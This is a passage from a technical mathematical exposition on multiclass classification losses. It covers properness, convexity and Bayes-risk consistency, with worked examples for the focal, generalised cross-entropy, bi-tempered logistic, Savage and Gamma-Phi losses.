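L_y(a) = max_q { V(q) + a · q } − a_y.

For each q, the expression in braces is linear in a plus a constant. A maximum of such functions is convex, and subtracting a_y keeps it convex. The argument doesn't depend on whether ℓ_y is convex in p. Williamson and colleagues reach the same result using second derivatives and conclude that a suitable link can make any continuous proper loss convex.

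V must be differentiable for the recipe to assign activations to each p, and strictly concave for the activations to determine p. The activations must also stay in the set that the recipe covers, and that set must be convex. The log loss meets these last two conditions because the slope of the entropy becomes infinite at the boundary of the simplex, and every activation vector corresponds to some interior p. The slope of 1 − Σ p_i² stays finite, so some activations fall outside the set. For example, (3, 0, 0) would give p = (1.33, −0.17, −0.17), which is not a probability vector. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the domain of these links causes problems.

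The squared error can be both bounded and convex here because this restriction keeps the activations bounded. The earlier argument against bounded convex losses applies only when the activations are unbounded.

Using the formula with the maximum for every a removes the restriction. The link then maps a to the point of the simplex nearest to a/2, and the conditional risk is still minimised at p = η. But outside the original domain the loss no longer equals the squared error. With activations (−10, 0, 0) and true class 1, the predicted probabilities are (0, 0.5, 0.5) and their squared error is 1.5, while the convex loss is 10.5 and keeps growing as the first activation falls. Making the loss convex over all activations therefore brings back the unlimited penalty that robust losses are meant to avoid.

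Matching is sufficient for convexity but not necessary. For example, the log loss is also convex with p_i = a_i/2 + c, wherever all the probabilities are positive, because −ln is convex. For smooth losses and links, *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses* (Reid, Williamson and Sun, 2012) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that compares the curvature of V with the rate at which the link changes.

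They also tested whether the link matters in practice. They kept the log loss fixed and trained classifiers by boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, on 4,800 points from three overlapping two-dimensional clusters. Five links, ranging between two extremes, gave clearly different test accuracies after the same number of rounds. This is consistent with the result about the minimiser, which doesn't cover how quickly training reaches it. That result also assumes that the prediction at each input can be chosen independently. Reid and colleagues note that when the model is restricted, the link can change the lowest risk the model can achieve. For instance, a linear model followed by softmax represents different probability functions from a linear model followed by p_i = a_i/2 + c.

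### Properness is stronger than consistency

Strict properness implies consistency through the earlier lemma on losses defined through predicted probabilities. If a loss is strictly proper, G_η has a unique minimiser, p = η, whose largest entries are by definition on the most probable classes. This satisfies assumption 3, both inside the simplex and on its boundary. A strictly proper loss is therefore classification calibrated if it meets the lemma's continuity assumption and its link preserves order and reaches every interior p. This result does not require convexity, and it applies to squared error after softmax, which is therefore Bayes-risk consistent.

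The link has to preserve order because the prediction is the class with the largest activation. If a link swapped classes 1 and 2, the predicted probabilities would still be right at the minimum, but the largest activation would be on the wrong class. Softmax preserves order, and so does the matching link of any strictly proper loss that treats all classes alike.

The converse fails, since −p_y with softmax is consistent but not proper. The posteriors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) both have their minimum at (1, 0, 0), so one cannot recover the posterior from the prediction. Other improper losses distort the probabilities reversibly, so one still can.

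### Distorted probabilities that one can recover

Suppose a loss has its minimum at the normalised square of the posterior η. If η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives p = (0.658, 0.237, 0.105). Taking square roots of p and renormalising recovers η.

A simple loss of this kind is 2(1 − √p_y), a member of the generalised cross-entropy family. Its expected value is 2(1 − Σ η_i √p_i). The numbers √p_i form a vector of length one, so the sum is largest when that vector points in the direction of η, which means that p_i is proportional to η_i². After softmax, taking square roots and renormalising has the same effect as halving every activation before applying softmax. If we call the resulting probabilities q, the loss becomes

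2(1 − q_y / √(Σ q_j²)),

and this is strictly proper as a function of q. The original loss is improper when we read the softmax output as the prediction. It is strictly proper composite when we use softmax(a/2) as the link. Nothing about training has changed, only the way we read the activations afterwards.

Williamson and colleagues characterise the continuous losses whose minimisation reveals the class probabilities, using the loss vectors from Tewari and Bartlett's geometry. Every posterior must have exactly one optimal loss vector, and every loss vector the model can produce must be optimal for exactly one posterior. The Crammer–Singer hinge fails because the posteriors (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) share their optimal loss vector.

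Improper losses are common in practice. In *Calm Composite Losses*, Bao and Charoenphakdee (2025) identify several losses as improper and question the class probabilities taken from models trained with them. They then prove that these losses are strictly proper composite with an appropriate link, and give a sufficient condition, which they call calmness, for a loss to have such a representation. They also give a general formula for the map that recovers the true probabilities and illustrate the recovery in simulations.

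According to Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026), in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, this work covers the focal loss, which is popular in computer vision:

ℓ_y(p) = −(1 − p_y)^γ ln p_y, with γ ≥ 0.

The first factor reduces the loss on examples that the model classifies confidently and correctly, so training concentrates on hard ones. When γ = 0, the focal loss is the log loss.

For a loss that depends on p only through p_y, one can derive the recovery map in a few lines. Write the loss as ℓ(p_y), where ℓ is decreasing and strictly convex. At a minimum inside the simplex, moving a tiny amount of probability from one class to another must leave the expected loss unchanged to first order. So η_i ℓ′(p_i) has the same value for every class, and

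η_i is proportional to 1/|ℓ′(p_i)|.

For the log loss, 1/|ℓ′(p)| = p and there is nothing to correct. For 2(1 − √p_y) it is √p, as above. For the focal loss,

|ℓ′(p)| = (1 − p)^(γ−1) · (γ ln(1/p) + (1 − p)/p).

With γ = 2 and posterior η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the expected loss is smallest at about (0.426, 0.325, 0.248). The minimising probabilities are flatter than η here, whereas squaring made them sharper. Applying the formula to these three numbers and normalising recovers η.

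Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2021), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the focal loss is classification calibrated for every γ but strictly proper only at γ = 0, and derived this map. The map keeps the order of the classes, so it can't change the error rate. They also found that the loss doesn't always flatten the probabilities. The largest predicted probability is always too low when it is between one half and one, but it can be too high when it is smaller and there are many classes. Shah and colleagues add that very rare classes can end up with too little probability, which is a drawback because people often choose the focal loss to help rare classes.

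The recovery works at the minimiser, which a trained network may not reach. Charoenphakdee and colleagues first tested it on a one-dimensional problem with three classes and known posteriors. Small networks trained with the focal loss predicted the right classes but underestimated the top class's probability. Temperature scaling, which divides all activations by one constant tuned on held-out data, left a large gap between the estimated and true probabilities. The recovery map removed nearly all of it.

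The results on photographs were mixed. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, the map cut the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network trained with γ = 3 from about 13% to 0.6%. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of everyday objects, it worsened the calibration of normally trained networks. Charoenphakdee and colleagues attribute this to networks that overfit and never reach the focal minimiser, and the map did become less effective with less data or larger networks. The focal loss makes a network underconfident, which can partly cancel the overconfidence that overfitting usually causes. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024) gives a similar explanation. It splits the focal loss into a proper loss and a map that raises confidence, and argues that the resulting underconfidence on training data improves calibration on test data. A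 low calibration error on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a loss is proper.

### What the other probabilities are for

If all mistakes are equally bad and the model must always answer, it only needs to identify the most probable class. The three models below would all have the same error rate, but they would lead to different decisions if some mistakes were worse than others or if the model could decline to answer.

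Suppose that the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for passing the case to a person. Answering is then worthwhile only if the top class has a probability of at least 0.6. When the true class probabilities are η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a model that minimises the log loss outputs 0.5 for class 1 and passes the case on. A model that minimises 2(1 − √p_y) outputs 0.658 for class 1, so it answers even though it is right only half the time, and the expected penalty is 0.5 instead of 0.4. The focal loss can instead make the output probability too low. With two classes and γ = 2, an output of 0.6 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.75, so the same threshold rejects some predictions that are right almost three times in four. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022), which studies models that can hand a case to an expert, therefore draws on strictly proper composite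 losses, whose minimisers give both the class and its probability.

Unequal costs cause a similar problem. Suppose missing a case of class 3 costs 5 and missing a case of either other class costs 1. The best prediction is the class with the largest product of probability and cost. For the true posterior the products are 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0, so we should predict class 3, at an expected cost of 0.8. With the squared and normalised probabilities the products are 0.658, 0.237 and 0.526, so we would predict class 1, at an expected cost of 1.3.

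Class frequencies may also change between training and use. A disease might make up a third of the training cases but 60% of the cases during an outbreak. If the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, one can correct the posterior by multiplying each entry by its class's new frequency divided by the old one, and then renormalising. Suppose three classes were equally common in training and now have frequencies of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The posterior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.357, 0.214, 0.429), so class 3 is now the most probable. The same correction turns (0.658, 0.237, 0.105) into (0.544, 0.196, 0.260), where class 1 is still the most probable.

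Both corrections multiply the probabilities by weights and choose the class with the largest product. Williamson and colleagues prove that a continuous loss on p is strictly proper exactly when it leads to the right choice for every set of positive weights. This is because any two different probability vectors differ in the ratio between some pair of classes, so some set of weights leads to a different choice for each vector. Consistency for the error rate covers only equal weights. Reid and Williamson had shown the same equivalence for two classes, where the weights reduce to a single threshold on the probability.

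When the weights are known before training, one can build them into the loss instead. Logit-adjusted losses, which *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* generalises, do this for class frequencies by shifting the activations. A model trained this way can make the right decisions for those weights without giving the posterior. If the weights change later, one has to recover the posterior or retrain the model.

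## Why the bi-tempered logistic loss is consistent although it is not convex

The bi-tempered logistic loss of Amid and colleagues is a strictly proper loss applied after a link that preserves the order of the classes. The temperature t1 determines the proper loss, and the temperature t2 determines the link. How the two temperatures compare affects whether the loss is convex but not whether it is consistent.

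### The tempered logarithm and exponential

For any temperature t other than 1, the tempered logarithm is

log_t(x) = (x^(1−t) − 1) / (1 − t),

and the ordinary logarithm is its limit as t approaches 1. For example, log_0(x) = x − 1, log_0.5(x) = 2(√x − 1) and log_2(x) = 1 − 1/x. All of these functions increase with x and equal zero at x = 1, but they behave differently near x = 0. The ordinary logarithm falls to minus infinity there, whereas for t below 1 the tempered logarithm stops at −1/(1 − t). At x = 0.001, ln x is −6.91 and log_0.5(x) is −1.94, which is already close to its floor of −2. (The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where these functions originated.)

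The tempered exponential is the inverse function,

exp_t(x) = [1 + (1 − t)x]_+^(1/(1−t)),

where [·]_+ replaces negative numbers with zero. For t above 1 it shrinks like a power of x as x goes to minus infinity, which is much slower than the ordinary exponential. For instance, exp_2(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x below 1, so exp_2(−10) is 0.091, while exp(−10) is 0.000045.

### The tempered softmax

Ordinary softmax has the form p_i = exp(a_i − λ), where λ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. The tempered version keeps this form and changes the exponential:

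p_i = exp_t2(a_i − λ(a)), with λ(a) chosen so that the entries of p sum to one.

For t2 above 1, the sum falls continuously from infinity to zero as λ increases, so exactly one value of λ works. There is no general formula for it. Amid and colleagues suggest a binary search or a short iteration from an earlier paper, Amid, Warmuth and Srinivasan (2019), *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence*. The iteration subtracts the largest activation μ from all of them, which gives a vector b with largest entry 0. It starts from c = b and repeats two steps:

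1. Compute Z = exp_t2(c_1) + … + exp_t2(c_k).
2. Replace c with Z^(1−t2) b.

Once c has settled, p_i = exp_t2(c_i)/Z and λ = μ − log_t2(1/Z).

For t2 = 2 and activations (−1, −2.33, −4), b is (0, −1.33, −3). The successive values of Z are 1.679, 1.916, 1.979 and 1.995, approaching 2. The vector c approaches (0, −0.67, −1.5), whose tempered exponentials are 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing these by 2 gives p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The supplement to the 2019 paper proves convergence for two classes and t above 1, and extends the argument to more classes. Each step brings c closer to zero and so raises Z, but Z can't exceed k because none of its terms exceeds 1.

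The same supplement solves the case of two classes with t2 = 2 exactly. If m is the activation of the true class minus that of the other, then

p_y = 1 / (1 − m/2 + √(m²/4 + 1)).

At m = −10 this probability is 0.090, whereas softmax would give 0.000045. Because of the heavy tail, the true class also needs a lead of about 99 to reach a probability of 0.99, compared with 4.6 under softmax.

Amid and colleagues illustrated the purpose of the heavy tail on their two-dimensional toy problem, this time with wrong labels close to the true boundary. With the log loss, the learned boundary stretched to fit those labels. With t1 = 1 and t2 = 4, which makes the tail heavy but leaves the loss unbounded, the network handled the noise by assigning more even class probabilities.

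### The loss on predicted probabilities

The other temperature enters through a convex function chosen to have log_t as its gradient:

F_t(p) = Σ_i [ p_i log_t(p_i) + (1 − p_i^(2−t)) / (2 − t) ].

Its second derivative in p_i is p_i^(−t), which is positive, so F_t is strictly convex. Its negative can therefore serve as the concave function V that generates a proper loss. The corresponding Bregman divergence between the posterior and the prediction is

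D_t(η, p) = Σ_i [ η_i log_t(η_i) − η_i log_t(p_i) − (η_i^(2−t) − p_i^(2−t)) / (2 − t) ].

Training data contain one observed label per example, not a posterior. Replacing η with the vector that has a 1 for the observed class y and 0 elsewhere, and setting t = t1, gives the loss

ℓ_y(p) = −log_t1(p_y) − (1 − Σ_j p_j^(2−t1)) / (2 − t1).

The bi-tempered logistic loss is this expression with p computed by the tempered softmax at temperature t2. Amid and colleagues define it for 0 ≤ t1 < 1 < t2. At t1 = 1, the last term vanishes because the probabilities sum to one, and ℓ_y becomes the log loss. At t1 = 0, ℓ_y is half the squared error. Both are proper losses, and intermediate values of t1 interpolate between them.

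For t1 below 1, the first term is at most 1/(1 − t1) and the second is never positive, so the loss never exceeds 1/(1 − t1). It approaches this bound when the model puts all its probability on one wrong class. Amid and colleagues derive a looser bound, 2/(1 − t1)², from a general inequality. In their image experiments, they used t1 = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for different datasets, which limits the loss of any one example to 2, 5 and 10 respectively.

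### Equal temperatures give a convex loss

When t1 = t2 = t, the link that matches F_t maps each p to the activations log_t(p_i), up to a common constant, and the tempered softmax inverts this map. The loss is then a matching loss, so it is convex by the earlier duality argument. Softmax with the log loss is convex for the same reason.

For t below 1 this holds only on part of the activation space. The tempered logarithm is bounded below, so the tempered softmax assigns probability zero to an activation that lies too far below the others. With two classes and t = 0, the true class has probability (1 + m)/2 for m between −1 and 1, and the loss is (1 − m)²/4, a convex quadratic. At m = −1 the probability reaches 0 and the loss reaches 1, where it stays for every lower m. The loss is not convex over all m because its slope drops from 0 to −1 as m increases past −1, and the slope of a convex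 function never decreases.

Amid and colleagues state the restriction as a_i ≥ −1/(1 − t), up to a constant added to all the activations. Taken literally, this excludes no activation vector, because adding a large enough constant makes any vector satisfy it. Their proof requires the inequality to hold for the normalised activations, a_i − λ(a). The problem doesn't arise for the bi-tempered loss in its intended range, where t2 is above 1 and every activation vector gives strictly positive probabilities.

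### Why t1 below t2 breaks convexity

The closed formula for two classes shows how the loss flattens when the temperatures differ. The table gives the loss at four values of m, the lead of the true class, with the log loss in the second column.

| m | t1 = 1, t2 = 1 | t1 = 1, t2 = 2 | t1 = 0.5, t2 = 1 | t1 = 0.5, t2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| −10 | 10.00 | 2.41 | 1.99 | 1.33 |
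| −20 | 20.00 | 3.05 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| −100 | 100.00 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 1.79 |

With t1 = 0.5 and t2 = 2, the loss rises by 0.94 as m falls from 0 to −10 but by only 0.19 as m falls from −10 to −20. A convex loss would rise at least as much over the second interval as over the first.

Boundedness explains why the loss isn't convex in the last two columns, but an unbounded loss can also fail to be convex. With t1 = 1 and t2 = 2, the loss is unbounded but grows roughly like the logarithm of the margin by which the wrong class wins, which is too slow for a convex function. In the gradient, each class j's term has a factor p_j^(t2−t1). This factor is 1 when the temperatures are equal. When t1 is below t2, it goes to zero as p_j does, so a badly misclassified example has less and less effect on the activations.

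In a 2017 version of the earlier paper, Amid and Warmuth worked out where the curvature of the earlier loss changes sign for two classes. That loss equals the bi-tempered loss at t1 = 1. By their equation, when t2 = 2 the loss is convex where the true class has a probability above about 0.40 and concave below that. It still decreases everywhere as that probability rises. A function like this, which descends without separate dips, is called quasi-convex.

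### The minimum is at the posterior

Amid and colleagues state consistency as their Proposition 2. The proof begins with the conditional risk at posterior η, which is, apart from a constant,

G_η(p) = Σ_i [ −η_i log_t1(p_i) + p_i^(2−t1) / (2 − t1) ].

They state that its minimiser is p = η. This follows from the general theorem on Bregman divergences, but for this loss one can also check it directly. The derivative of the i-th term with respect to p_i is

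p_i^(−t1) (p_i − η_i),

which is negative when p_i is below η_i and positive when it is above. Each term therefore has its only minimum at p_i = η_i. The entries of η sum to one, so a single probability vector can minimise all the terms together. The loss is strictly proper.

The link uses exp_t2, which is increasing, so a class with a larger activation also has a larger probability. At the minimum the probabilities equal η, so the class with the largest activation is a most probable class. This argument does not depend on how t1 compares with t2, and it does not require the conditional risk to be convex in the activations.

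For η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the minimising activations are log_t2(η_i), up to a common constant:

| Link temperature | Activations at the minimum | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| t2 = 1 (softmax) | (−0.69, −1.20, −1.61) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| t2 = 2 | (−1, −2.33, −4) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| t2 = 4 | (−2.33, −12.01, −41.33) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |

A higher t2 spreads the activations out but doesn't change the posterior they represent. The lowest conditional risk doesn't change either, and at t1 = 0.5 it is 0.524 in every row. A model that ranks class 2 first has a conditional risk at least 0.016 above that minimum, whatever the value of t2. The corresponding gap for the log loss was 0.025.

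### When a class is impossible

The published proof assumes that some activation vector attains the minimum, which excludes posteriors with a zero entry. Wang and Scott identified this omission, but their theorem doesn't cover the missing case because it applies to a different family of losses, built from the differences between pairs of activations.

The compactness lemma for losses defined through predicted probabilities does fill it. The following step is an original derivation from that lemma, not part of the published proof. The lemma has three requirements, and the bi-tempered loss meets them all for 0 ≤ t1 < 1 < t2:

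- **Continuity.** Both terms of ℓ_y are finite and continuous on the whole closed simplex. Where p_y = 0, the first term equals 1/(1 − t1), so there isn't even an infinite value to deal with.
- **The link.** The tempered softmax preserves order, and it reaches every p in the interior of the simplex from the activations log_t2(p_i).
- **The minimiser.** If η_i = 0, the i-th term of G_η is p_i^(2−t1)/(2 − t1), which is smallest at p_i = 0. The other terms have their minima at p_i = η_i as before. The only minimiser on the closed simplex is therefore η itself, including when η is on the boundary.

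So the loss is classification calibrated at every posterior. It is also non-negative and continuous in the activations, so it is Bayes-risk consistent. Amid and colleagues' conclusion is correct, and the missing case required no new condition on the temperatures.

For example, let η = (0.7, 0.3, 0), t1 = 0.5 and t2 = 2. Activations of about (−0.44, −2.37, −99) give the third class a probability of 0.01 and have a conditional risk about 0.0007 above the infimum. With activations of about (−0.43, −2.34, −999), the third probability is 0.001 and the excess risk is about 0.00002. To approach the infimum, the third activation must go to minus infinity. The heavy tail makes it fall much further than it would under softmax, where a probability of 0.001 corresponds to an activation near −7. But the predicted probabilities converge to (0.7, 0.3, 0), with class 1 clearly the most probable.

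Any activations that rank class 2 first have a conditional risk at least 0.057 above the infimum. This bound is the minimum excess over the closed simplex under that ranking constraint, and it occurs at p = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The exponential loss with activations constrained to sum to zero had no such gap at this posterior.

### The earlier loss and its missing term

The earlier two-temperature loss uses the same tempered softmax but stops after the first term:

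L_y(a) = −log_t1(p_y).

The bi-tempered logistic loss includes several older methods as special cases. Setting t1 = 1 gives t-logistic regression, a robust method from 2010. Setting t2 = 1 gives the generalised cross-entropy family, which includes the loss 2(1 − √p_y) discussed above as the case t1 = 0.5.

For 0 < t1 < 1, the recovery formula derived earlier for losses that depend only on p_y makes η_i proportional to p_i^t1 at the minimum. Equivalently,

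p_i is proportional to η_i^(1/t1).

At t1 = 0.5, this is the squared posterior described earlier. At t1 = 0.2, it is the fifth power, so (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.919, 0.071, 0.009) after normalization. A positive power never changes which entry is largest, so minimizing the loss still gives the right class.

Amid and Warmuth used this fact to prove consistency, using a published criterion that requires a unique minimising activation vector, with entries summing to zero, at every posterior. When t2 is at least 1 and a class has probability zero, no such vector exists, so the proof has the same gap as its successor. The same lemma closes the gap, because the loss is continuous on the closed simplex for t1 below 1, and its only minimiser there is the normalised power of η, which assigns zero to classes with probability zero and preserves the order of the others.

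Up to a constant, the earlier loss lacks the term Σ_j p_j^(2−t1)/(2 − t1). This term doesn't depend on the label. It penalises concentrated predictions because it is largest when the model puts all its probability on one class and smallest when the probabilities are equal. Without it, the derivative of the conditional risk with respect to p_i at p = η is −η_i^(1−t1). In the running example with t1 = 0.5, the three derivatives are −0.707, −0.548 and −0.447. Moving a little probability from class 3 to class 1 therefore lowers the risk, so the minimum is at a sharper distribution than η. The extra term adds η_i^(1−t1) to each derivative, which makes all of them zero at p = η.

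### Is the earlier loss improper?

Amid and colleagues say that losses based on the Tsallis divergence are not proper, and that properness is a requirement for many real-world applications. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Amid and colleagues asked them to explain the claim better. The request was reasonable, because the Tsallis divergence itself,

−Σ_i η_i log_t(p_i / η_i),

is smallest at p = η. The trouble comes from estimating it with labels. For an ordinary logarithm, ln(p_i/η_i) splits into ln p_i − ln η_i, and the second part doesn't depend on the model, so training can ignore it. The tempered logarithm of a ratio doesn't split in this way. Written out, the part of the divergence that depends on p is

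−Σ_i η_i^t log_t(p_i),

in which class i has weight η_i^t. Labels drawn from the data appear with frequency η_i instead. Averaging −log_t(p_y) over them gives the weights η_i, and the minimum moves.

The discrepancy is invisible with a single observed label, since 0^t = 0 and 1^t = 1, so the divergence looks like a good loss. Amid and Warmuth had already traced the exponent 1/t1 to this approximation in 2017 and observed that minimising the loss implicitly treats the labels as draws from the tempered distribution.

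The Bregman divergence avoids the problem because it is linear in η, apart from a term that doesn't involve p. Averaging the loss over sampled labels therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence, up to a constant. The loss is proper because its risk has its minimum at p = η. Amid and colleagues give unbiasedness as the reason, but that alone is not enough, since the average of any loss is an unbiased estimate of that loss's own risk.

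The proper loss and the older, improper one are both based on Tsallis entropies, a family that generalises Shannon entropy, so the entropy does not explain why the older loss is improper either. On the simplex, F_t equals the negative Tsallis entropy of order 2 − t, divided by 2 − t, up to an additive constant. The proper loss uses the tangent planes of this entropy, whereas the improper loss uses a tempered logarithm of a ratio.

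Information theorists call the earlier loss on probabilities the α-loss, with α = 1/t1. *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (2019) gives the same result in that notation. The unique minimiser is the α-tilted posterior, proportional to η_i^α, which equals the true posterior only at α = 1, where the loss is the log loss.

*Being Properly Improper* (2021) treats the tilt as useful. If the posterior of the training labels has been distorted, a loss that distorts it in the opposite direction might recover the original. The paper calls a loss that can do this "twist-proper" and shows that the α-loss is twist-proper but the focal loss is not.

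Suppose the clean posterior for two classes is (0.8, 0.2) and 20% of the labels have been flipped. The posterior of the observed labels is then (0.68, 0.32), which a strictly proper loss would recover. The earlier loss with t1 ≈ 0.544 has its minimum at the clean posterior, (0.8, 0.2). However, the t1 that recovers the clean posterior varies with the input. With the same t1 and the same noise, the loss gives 0.61 for a clean probability of 0.6, but only 0.93 for a clean probability of 1.

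So the earlier loss is improper if the outputs of the tempered softmax are read as class probabilities, but for t1 > 0, raising each output to the power t1 and normalising recovers η at the minimum. The loss is therefore strictly proper composite with a different link. At t1 = 0, η can no longer be recovered, because the earlier loss becomes 1 − p_y, whose minimum identifies only the most probable class. The bi-tempered loss at t1 = 0 is half the squared error, and its minimum is still at η.

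## Which other non-convex losses are consistent and which are not

The bi-tempered loss is consistent because it is strictly proper and its link preserves order. Many other robust losses are not proper, and for some the class probabilities cannot be recovered from the minimizer, so their consistency needs a different argument. According to *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification*, checking whether a multiclass loss is calibrated requires delicate analysis. For one large group of losses, however, it is enough to check the slope of a function of one variable.

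### Losses that depend only on the true class's probability

Suppose that L_y(a) = ℓ(p_y), where p is the softmax of the activations. The log loss, the focal loss and the mean absolute error all have this form. The following criterion is an original derivation from the compactness lemma, not a published theorem. The loss is Bayes-risk consistent if

1. ℓ is continuous and strictly decreasing on [0, 1], where ℓ(0) may be infinite, and
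2. ℓ has a negative slope at every p from 1/k to 1/2.

By the lemma, it is enough to show that a minimiser of G_η(p) = Σ η_i ℓ(p_i) never has a largest entry on a class y that is less probable than some other class x. Suppose that it did. If p_x < p_y, exchanging the two entries changes G_η by

−(η_x − η_y)(ℓ(p_x) − ℓ(p_y)),

which is negative. If the two entries are equal, with common value s, moving a small amount ε from y to x changes G_η by about (η_x − η_y) ℓ′(s) ε, which is also negative. Either way p was not a minimiser.

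The slope matters only when two classes tie for the largest entry. Because the k entries sum to one and two of them share the largest value, that value is at least 1/k and at most 1/2. The argument doesn't require ℓ to be convex in p or the loss to be convex in the activations.

### Generalised cross-entropy and mean absolute error

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, introduced the loss

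ℓ(p_y) = (1 − p_y^q) / q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

Zhang and Sabuncu designed the generalized cross-entropy loss, ℓ(p_y) = (1 − p_y^q)/q with 0 < q ≤ 1, as a compromise between the log loss and the mean absolute error. It approaches the log loss as q goes to zero, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p_y, the mean absolute error up to scale. The slope of ℓ is −p_y^(q−1), which is negative for every p_y above zero, so the loss is consistent for every q in this range.

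For q below 1, the recovery formula for losses that depend only on p_y makes η_i proportional to p_i^(1−q) at the minimum. Hence

p_i is proportional to η_i^(1/(1−q)),

and a class with probability zero gets zero. This is the power found earlier for the two-temperature loss without its extra term, with q = 1 − t1. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, obtain the same exponent for a minimax version of the loss.

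For η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) the minimising probabilities become sharper as q rises:

| q | Predicted probabilities at the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| 0.5 | (0.66, 0.24, 0.11) |
| 0.7 | (0.81, 0.15, 0.04) |
| 0.9 | (0.994, 0.006, 0.0001) |
| 1 (mean absolute error) | (1, 0, 0) |

One can recover η as before when q < 1, but the result becomes more sensitive to small errors in the model's output as q approaches 1. Suppose that at q = 0.9 a trained model gives the third class a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.0001, and takes the difference from the first class. The recovered probability of the third class is then 0.24 instead of 0.20.

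At q = 1 the true class probabilities cannot be recovered, because the minimum identifies only a most probable class. The loss is then 1 − p_y, which Bondugula and colleagues point out is the expected 0-1 loss of a randomised classifier that picks class i with probability p_i.

### The multiclass Savage loss

The Savage loss comes from work on boosting that is robust to outliers. Its multiclass version is

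L_y(a) = (1 − p_y)², with p = softmax(2a).

Doubling the activations does not affect consistency because it changes neither their order nor the set of probabilities they can reach. With two classes, the loss is half the squared error and therefore strictly proper, but with more classes it lacks the squared error's terms for the other classes and is not proper.

By the criterion above, the multiclass Savage loss is Bayes-risk consistent for any number of classes, because ℓ(p) = (1 − p)² is continuous and strictly decreasing on [0, 1], and its slope, −2(1 − p), is zero only at p = 1, outside the range from 1/k to 1/2. Wang and Scott wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, nobody knew whether this loss was calibrated, and there seems to be no published answer since. Their own theorem, described below, does not apply to it.

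The minimiser shows what happens to the probabilities. At the minimum, η_i(1 − p_i) must have a common value μ for every class with p_i > 0, and a class whose η_i does not exceed μ gets no probability at all. So

p_i = max(0, 1 − μ/η_i),

with μ chosen so that the entries sum to one. (A class with η_i = 0 also gets zero.) For η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), μ is about 0.194 and the minimiser is about (0.613, 0.355, 0.032). All three entries are positive, so one can recover η, which is proportional to 1/(1 − p_i).

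For η = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), if we assume that only the first two classes have positive entries, the sum condition gives μ = 0.2. The third class has probability 0.1, which is below μ, so the assumption holds and the minimiser is (2/3, 1/3, 0). For η = (0.64, 0.32, 0.04), the same calculation gives μ ≈ 0.213 and the same minimiser. Class 1 is twice as probable as class 2 in both cases, and the output preserves this ratio but not the probability of the third class, so no map can recover the posterior from the output. A system that should answer only when the top class has a probability of at least 0.62 should decline in the first case and answer in the second, but the two outputs are identical.

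For these posteriors, the third activation has to fall without limit even though all three classes have positive probability. With the log loss, this happens only on the boundary of the simplex, where at least one class has probability zero.

### Gamma-Phi losses

Wang and Scott's theorem concerns a family that compares activations in pairs instead of going through predicted probabilities. A Gamma-Phi loss has the form

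L_y(a) = γ( Σ_{j≠y} φ(a_y − a_j) ),

where φ never increases and γ never decreases. The inner sum is large when rivals of the true class have high activations, and γ then rescales it. With φ(t) = exp(−t) the inner sum equals (1 − p_y)/p_y, so γ(x) = ln(1 + x) gives the log loss. With γ(x) = x the loss is a plain sum over rivals, the Weston–Watkins form in the earlier table.

Wang and Scott prove that the loss is classification calibrated under two conditions:

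- γ is unbounded and has a continuous derivative that is positive at every x ≥ 0.
- φ is differentiable, never increases, comes arbitrarily close to zero, and has a negative slope at 0.

Neither condition involves convexity. The paper describes its result as the first known full justification of calibration for a family of non-convex multiclass losses. The result also covers the boundary cases missing from Zhang's 2004 proof and from the 2009 proof for a smoothed hinge.

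The proof is by contradiction. If calibration fails, there is a sequence of activation vectors a(1), a(2), … whose conditional risk approaches its infimum, even though they all give the highest activation to the same class y, which is less probable than some class x. Adding a constant to every activation in a vector changes neither the ranking nor the risk, so we can shift each vector to make its largest activation 0. Then, along some subsequence, each class's activation either converges or tends to minus infinity.

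The first step shows that y's lead over x must vanish in the limit. Exchanging the activations of x and y lowers the conditional risk by

(η_x − η_y)(L_x(a) − L_y(a)).

Suppose the lead stayed above some positive amount. Then the inner sum for x would exceed the inner sum for y by at least a fixed amount. The risk is bounded along the sequence and η_x is positive, so L_x is bounded. Because γ is unbounded, the inner sum for x is bounded too. The derivative of γ has a positive minimum on a bounded interval, so the exchange would lower the risk by at least a fixed amount each time. This is impossible once the risk is close enough to its infimum.

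Next, Wang and Scott set aside the classes whose activations fall to minus infinity. These classes add nothing to the losses of the remaining classes, because φ tends to zero, and their own contribution to the risk does not depend on the remaining activations. The limits of the remaining activations must therefore minimise the conditional risk of the smaller problem on the remaining classes, with the posterior rescaled to those classes. Classes x and y are both in this smaller problem and tie there.

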